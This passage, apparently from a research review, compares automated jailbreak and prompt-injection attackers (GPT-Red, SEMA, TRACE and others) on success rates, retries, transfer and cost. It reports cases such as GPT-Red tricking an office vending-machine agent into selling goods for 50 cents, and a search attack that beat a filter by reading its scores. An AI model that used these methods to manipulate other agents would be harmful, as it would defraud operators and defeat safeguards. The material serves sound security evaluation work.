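GPT-5.5, prompted to write a single attack without trying it first, did about as well as the people. It succeeded considerably more often when it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still with the same number of queries. Feedback and training both seem to help. GPT-Red also tended to use more queries when it could, which accounts for part of its overall lead.

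Nasr and colleagues found the opposite, with people beating their search attack. GPT-Red is a much stronger attacker than that search, but the human results aren't comparable either, because one pools everything that hundreds of participants found and the other is a success rate on a different set of scenarios. Wallace and colleagues point out that people may invent kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider.

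In another test, the attacker had ten tasks, each of which was to get a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini to leak data. The attacker could work on the tasks in any order and apply what it learned on one to another. GPT-Red and a prompted GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones.

Both attackers could carry lessons from one task to the next, so the difference comes from GPT-Red's training, not the extra memory. To measure the memory's value, OpenAI would have to rerun GPT-Red with no memory of earlier tasks. Ten tasks and three runs per attacker are also rather few for judging the size of the difference.

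In a test outside the laboratory, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, setting prices and taking orders. GPT-Red first practised on a simulation of the agent, where it could see which tools the agent used. It then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent: it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. The simulation closely matched the real system, so an attacker with a poorer copy might have done worse.

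Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine models, then tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight, where many of them failed. GPT-Red can still be useful on a new model because it can test new drafts there. Yin and colleagues' attacker can't do this, so its texts have to work the first time an unfamiliar model reads them. A tester would probably prefer GPT-Red's approach if they can query the new target, but would otherwise need texts that transfer.

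### Fixed and adaptive attacks on current models

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the model now resists both old attacks and new ones from GPT-Red. When Wallace and colleagues reran the human attacks from the 2025 competition on GPT-5.6, none really succeeded. GPT-Red, which was allowed to test its drafts, succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts on the same scenarios.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's broader tests, GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Direct injections succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time.

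Yin and colleagues' much smaller attacker got very different results on the same three models. With one attempt per case, it succeeded 2.9% of the time against Sol, 18.3% against Terra and 69.6% against Luna. This reverses the order in OpenAI's tests, where Luna was the most resistant.

The scenarios differ, and Yin and colleagues had trained against Terra and Luna but not Sol. Still, OpenAI had trained all three on GPT-Red's attacks, so a low success rate for GPT-Red partly reflects that training. Wallace and colleagues held back some attacks, datasets and types of task from the training, which makes their results more convincing. But even an adaptive test can miss attacks that another attacker would find.

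AI4I (2026), a research institute, compared fixed and adaptive jailbreak attacks on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Fixed templates, such as codes, ciphers and role-play, succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in about 50,000 attempts against each model. Nearly all the successes came from attacks that rewrote the prompt after a refusal, usually at the first or second rewrite. The templates were generic, though, so the comparison doesn't show how well a fixed script from a well-trained attacker would have worked.

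Anthropic also tests its models with adaptive injections. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of the Fable 5 system card, reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection. Such a ranking helps when choosing between models, but it doesn't measure how much an attacker would gain from practice.

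Success rates also depend heavily on the number of attempts and the kind of task. VentureBeat reported that injections against the older Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the agent operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, ten attempts would have given an 86% chance of at least one success. Some scenarios must therefore be much harder to attack than others, which an average over all of them hides.

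*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports how defences did against non-adaptive attacks in a separate section, so readers are less likely to mistake those results for evidence about a determined attacker. Later that year, Nasr and colleagues tested Google's Model Armor filter in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their search attack received the filter's verdicts and confidence scores and succeeded more than 90% of the time. An outsider who can't see those scores would have less information to guide an attack, so a defender could reasonably start by keeping them private.

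## Counting the cost of scripted and reply-reading attacks

Calls to the attacker, the target model and the judge can have very different prices, so an evaluator should count them separately. Training adds an upfront cost. Waiting time matters if the test has a deadline, and the number of messages matters if the target's operator is watching for attacks. Using a scripted attack reduces only some of these quantities.

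### One attempt with five messages

Suppose the tester in the Mars case has a five-message script, and a judge scores only the last reply. A second program reads every reply, and has the judge score it, before writing its next message. If neither stops early, the counts are:

| | Script | Reply-reading program |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker calls | 1 | 5 |
| Target calls | 5 | 5 |
| Judge calls | 1 | 5 |
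| Total calls | 7 | 15 |
| Messages the operator can see | 5 | 5 |

The script saves eight calls, but none of them are to the target model.

The number of calls is also a rough measure of compute. The scripted attacker writes all five messages in its single call, so it writes about as much text as the reply-reading attacker, but it reads less. If each message has 50 tokens and each reply 300, the reply-reading attacker reads 3,500 tokens of earlier conversation over the five turns, and the scripted attacker reads none. The target model reads 3,750 tokens and writes 1,500 in both cases.

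The script also reduces the time needed, but by a smaller proportion than it reduces the number of calls. If the attacker takes two seconds to write a message, the chatbot six to reply and the judge one to score, the reply-reading program needs 45 seconds. A script prepared beforehand needs 31, nearly all of it spent waiting for the chatbot.

Early stopping can make the reply-reading program use fewer calls than the script. If it succeeds on its second message, it has used six calls, two of them to the target model, while the script would have used seven, five of them to the target. *PsychJail*, whose training rewards early success, needed only 1.20 to 1.37 messages on average when it succeeded, or about four calls at three per turn. A tester can also stop a script at its first success by scoring every reply, which adds at most four judge calls.

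The number of messages an operator sees depends far more on retries than on the design of a single attempt. Rahman and colleagues report that X-Teaming's successes against GPT-4o took an average of 1.6 outlines, with 4.3 turns in the successful one. If each failed outline used all seven of its allowed turns, that is about 9 messages per success. On the same assumption, a success against Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 103 messages, because it needed 11 outlines with a limit of ten turns each.

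A tester can avoid some of those messages by trying scripts on another model first, and Feng and colleagues give this as a reason to measure transfer. If this screening removes 23% of the scripts, the tester sends 23% fewer to the real target. The number of successes can't rise, so the target calls per success fall by at most 23%.

SEMA's scripts failed against Llama 3.1 8B on about 23% of AdvBench requests. The scripts that worked on Llama succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini 91.1% of the time, compared with 83.3% for all scripts, so using only those scripts reduced the number needed per success by about 9%. Part of that reduction came from dropping hard requests, which doesn't help a tester who needs an answer for every request.

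### Where the money goes

An attack with *AMT-X* (2026), a multi-turn method that reads the target's replies, cost about 6.7 cents in fees. The attacker model accounted for 31% of this and the target models for the rest.

Judging can cost more than everything else combined. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes a system that develops attack strategies by trial and error, with three judges scoring every sample. The judges accounted for 54% to 72% of the spending, while the cost of generating the attacks was negligible. Scoring only the last reply would save a lot in such a system.

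Some researchers convert everything an attack uses to one unit. *AutoPI* (2026), which compares prompt-injection attacks, counts the tokens that the model servers generate and converts them to GPU time at 800 tokens per GPU-second. Each attacker gets 147 million tokens, or 51 GPU-hours. This conversion works for models on the researchers' own machines, but *AutoPI* sets no such budget for Claude Haiku 5.5, and its costs for that model exclude the fees.

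*Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) tracks target runs, attacker calls, time and money separately. It warns that a comparison of total cost must include the cost of every attacker-side component and treat retries the same way for every method. Separate figures seem better for most evaluators because the scarce resource differs between tests.

The first section's three-message Mars example shows how the choice can depend on the resource. The script succeeded 46% of the time and the careful tester who read replies 58%. If both repeat independent attempts until one works, the average costs are:

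| | Script | Careful tester |
|---|---|---|
| All calls per attempt | 5 | 9 |
| All calls per success | 10.9 | 15.5 |
| Target calls per success | 6.5 | 5.2 |

The script is cheaper if all calls cost the same. Reading replies is cheaper if calls to the target account for most of the cost. It also suits a tester who wants the operator to see as few messages as possible.

### SEMA's training budget

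Feng and colleagues trained SEMA on 416 requests, went through them three times and had the attacker write 28 scripts per request each time:

416 × 3 × 28 = 34,944 scripts.

At seven messages per script, the training target wrote at most 244,608 replies. Each script also needed one attacker call and one evaluator call, which brings the total to at most 314,496 calls. The self-tuning scripts add about 1% more calls, none of them to the target.

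Training SEMA's 8B attacker took eight hours on eight high-end H100 GPUs, or 64 GPU-hours. A 3B attacker took 48 GPU-hours. *AgenticRed* (2026), which searches for new attack programs, estimates that 120 hours on an H100 plus 120 hours on each of two cheaper GPUs cost $500 to $1,000. Even if the H100 accounted for the full $1,000, SEMA's 64 hours would cost about $530 at the same rate, plus the fees for nearly 35,000 calls to GPT-4.1-mini.

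The training figures don't show the saving that Feng and colleagues expected from writing scripts. According to *Not All Turns Matter*, training TRACE, a 3B attacker that reads replies, took about four hours on four A100s, an older GPU. That is about 16 GPU-hours, a third of the figure for SEMA's 3B attacker. Counting TRACE's preliminary run might double its total. Neither team looked for the shortest run that would work, so the gap may be weak evidence of how the two designs compare.

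### When the training pays for itself

If every call costs the same and each five-message attempt saves eight, SEMA's training pays for itself after

314,496 / 8 ≈ 39,300 attempts.

SEMA normally sends seven messages, though, and a reply-reading attack may stop early. A script of $T$ messages uses $T+2$ calls, and a reply-reading attack that averages $t$ turns uses $3t$. If $C$ is the number of training calls, the break-even point is

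$$n = \frac{C}{3t - T - 2}$$

| Messages in the script | Average turns when reading replies | Calls saved per attempt | Attempts to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 39,312 |
| 7 | 7 | 12 | 26,208 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 104,832 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | never |

However, counting all calls equally is misleading. About 78% of the training calls went to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that a tester can run locally. The calls that a script saves may be to a large commercial model that costs much more per call.

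An estimate based on prices is different, though not necessarily much lower. The attacker in AMT-X cost about 2 cents per attack. If a script cost nothing to write, recovering $530 would take about 27,000 attacks, or about 2,700 with an attacker model ten times as expensive. Savings on judge calls would lower both numbers, and the evaluator's fees during training would raise them.

Both calculations also assume that the two attacks succeed equally often. In practice, SEMA's training is valuable mostly because its scripts succeed more often than the messages of untrained attackers. A tester choosing between SEMA and a trained attacker that reads replies would pay for training either way, so only the difference in training cost would matter.

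### Spreading the cost over more targets

*S1-Evo* (2026), which attacks decision-making models rather than chatbots, gives a formula for spreading the cost of preparation. If preparing costs $C_{\text{prep}}$, each use costs $C_{\text{use}}$ and the tester uses the result $N$ times, then

$$\text{cost per use} = C_{\text{use}} + \frac{C_{\text{prep}}}{N}$$

Its attacker used 687 tokens per task, 43% fewer than a version of PAIR. Including each task's share of the preparation, the total was 1,091 tokens, only 9% fewer than that version of PAIR.

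Spread over a single test of 520 requests, SEMA's training calls would come to about 605 per attempt. Running ten scripts per request on each of ten target models would reduce that to about six per attempt. Using the same scripts for all ten models would also save attacker calls.

This only works if an attacker trained against one model also succeeds against others. SEMA's attacker, trained against Llama, wrote scripts that rarely worked on GPT-5.4, and retraining it against GPT-5.4 would mean paying for a commercial model instead of using a cheap local one. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) estimates that 10,000 training queries can cost more than $100 on a model such as GPT-5. At that rate, 244,608 replies would cost more than $2,400.

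That paper offers a cheaper way to prepare with PIMiner, a system that collects attack strategies without training a model. *AutoPI* ran it with 633 target calls. By *AutoPI*'s estimate, the attacker from *Climbing the Hill* needed about 90,000 over its three stages. *Agent Against Agent* puts PIMiner's cost at about $20, but this leaves out roughly $115 of attacker-model use that a subscription covered. With that included, PIMiner's preparation costs about as much as the 10,000 queries it is meant to avoid.

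Developing AutoRISE's strategies cost $116, and testing them on each new target cost $1 to $3. A low cost per target is most useful when the strategies still work on that target, as with the shared training queries in the Google DeepMind comparison.

### Where blind retries stop working

The simplest way to use a script writer is to send new scripts until one works, which is very effective at first. On GPT-oss-20B, SEMA succeeded on 37.6% of AdvBench requests with one script each. Feng and colleagues found that 20 scripts per request still failed on 19.2% of requests. If every request were equally hard, 20 independent scripts would fail on fewer than one request in 10,000.

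The table compares their results with two simple assumptions:

| Scripts per request | All requests equally hard | A fifth impossible, the rest equally hard | SEMA's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.6% | 37.6% | 37.6% |
| 5 | 90.5% | 76.7% | 68.7% |
| 10 | 99.1% | 79.9% | 76.3% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 80.0% | 80.8% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 80.0% | 84.2% |

SEMA's results are much closer to the third column, but they keep rising after that column levels off, so some requests must be very hard but not impossible. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the general pattern. On any one request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. This chance, averaged over many requests, falls far more slowly because after a while it depends mostly on the few requests with very low success rates.

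The later successes therefore take far more messages. With one script per request, SEMA sends up to 3,640 messages and succeeds on about 196 requests, or about 19 messages per success. After 20 scripts per request, about 100 requests still have not succeeded. Sending 30 more scripts for each of those takes up to 21,000 messages and adds about 18 successes, or nearly 1,200 messages per success.

It is risky to predict these later results from a few early attempts. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which introduced the attack that makes random changes to a request, fitted its success rates with the curve

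$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR@}N) = aN^{-b}$$

and used it to forecast the results of larger budgets. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success rates don't follow this curve cleanly, and that their shape depends on how much difficulty varies between requests. If the curve is drawn through SEMA's results at five and ten scripts, it predicts 88% at 50, about four points too high.

Retries also have to differ from one another. Resending the same script to a model set to give the same reply every time adds calls but no new chances. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking how many of the replies to each request are distinct. It also gives a way to estimate success for any smaller number of attempts from one batch. If $k$ of $M$ stored attempts on a request succeeded, the chance that $N$ of them, picked at random, include a success is

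$$1 - \binom{M-k}{N} \bigg/ \binom{M}{N}$$

With one success in 50, for example, 20 attempts have a 40% chance of including it.

Feedback might help with the requests that remain after 20 scripts. SEMA writes its twenty-first script without using the target model's replies to the first 20, so it can't take into account which message the model refused, or whether it refused at all. An attacker that read the replies could change the message that failed and keep the rest. In OpenAI's tests, attempts that built on earlier results outperformed independent ones by a wider margin as the number of queries grew.

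Reading replies within a conversation may help less on this model, because attacks in *Not All Turns Matter* rarely recovered from its early refusals. Starting a new conversation using what the attacker has learned may work better. Nobody seems to have tested either kind of feedback on the requests that SEMA's scripts failed on.

The closest evidence is TRACE's result on the same model, GPT-oss-20B. After training against that model, TRACE succeeded on 96.2% of HarmBench requests within three attempts of up to five messages each. SEMA succeeded on 91.9% with 50 scripts. Both results were judged by the HarmBench classifier. But SEMA had trained only against Llama 3.1 8B, so the different training targets could explain the whole gap.

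A sensible test would send five or ten scripts per request, then pass the requests on which every script failed to an attacker that reads replies. After five scripts, about 163 of the 520 AdvBench requests would remain. The evaluator could compare this attacker with sending more scripts for the same requests, using the same number of target calls.

### One conversation or many single messages

A multi-turn attack should also succeed more often than the same number of separate messages, or the conversation adds nothing. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports 86% success over five turns and 35% with a single turn, and attributes the difference to adaptation during the conversation. But five independent tries at 35% would reach 88% if every request were equally hard. Real requests vary in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower, but extra tries alone could explain much of the gap, just as larger budgets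 raised success rates in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

According to *Not All Turns Matter*, *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) argues that multi-turn attacks built from direct requests often gain little over repeated single-turn attempts, and that judging conversations can introduce extra errors. This may not hold for attacks such as SEMA, whose early messages prepare for the last one.

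Feng and colleagues gave SEMA and three single-message attacks up to 50 attempts on HarmBench. Jailbreak-R1 is a model trained to write varied attacks, and the last row is the method from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*:

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B, 1 attempt | Llama 3.1 8B, 10 attempts | Llama 3.1 8B, 50 attempts | GPT-4.1-mini, 1 attempt | GPT-4.1-mini, 10 attempts | GPT-4.1-mini, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
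| SEMA | 70.6% | 97.9% | 99.7% | 79.8% | 98.9% | 100.0% |
| ADV-LLM | 70.0% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 27.9% | 48.0% | 58.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 10.0% | 45.9% | 76.4% | 19.6% | 70.5% | 93.5% |
| Random changes | 5.3% | 33.4% | 68.1% | 14.2% | 45.5% | 68.0% |

Comparing the attacks over equal numbers of attempts favours SEMA, because each of its attempts can use up to seven messages. Comparing them by number of messages reverses the result on Llama, where five messages from ADV-LLM succeeded on 92.6% of requests and one SEMA script of up to seven messages succeeded on 70.6%. ADV-LLM had an unusual advantage in this test, because it had trained on HarmBench against a closely related model.

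On GPT-4.1-mini, SEMA does best whether we count scripts or messages. One script did better than ten messages from any of the single-message attacks, and five scripts, or up to 35 messages, reached 96.8%, more than Jailbreak-R1 reached with 50 messages. Repeated single messages can therefore match a conversation when the attacker has trained against the target, but they fell well short on GPT-4.1-mini, which none of the trained attackers had trained against.

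The comparison lacks a simple control, repeating the plain request. A single direct request succeeded 15.7% of the time on Llama, three times as often as a single request with random changes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) includes this control, sending each of 50 AdvBench requests in its original wording 100 times to Llama 2 7B.
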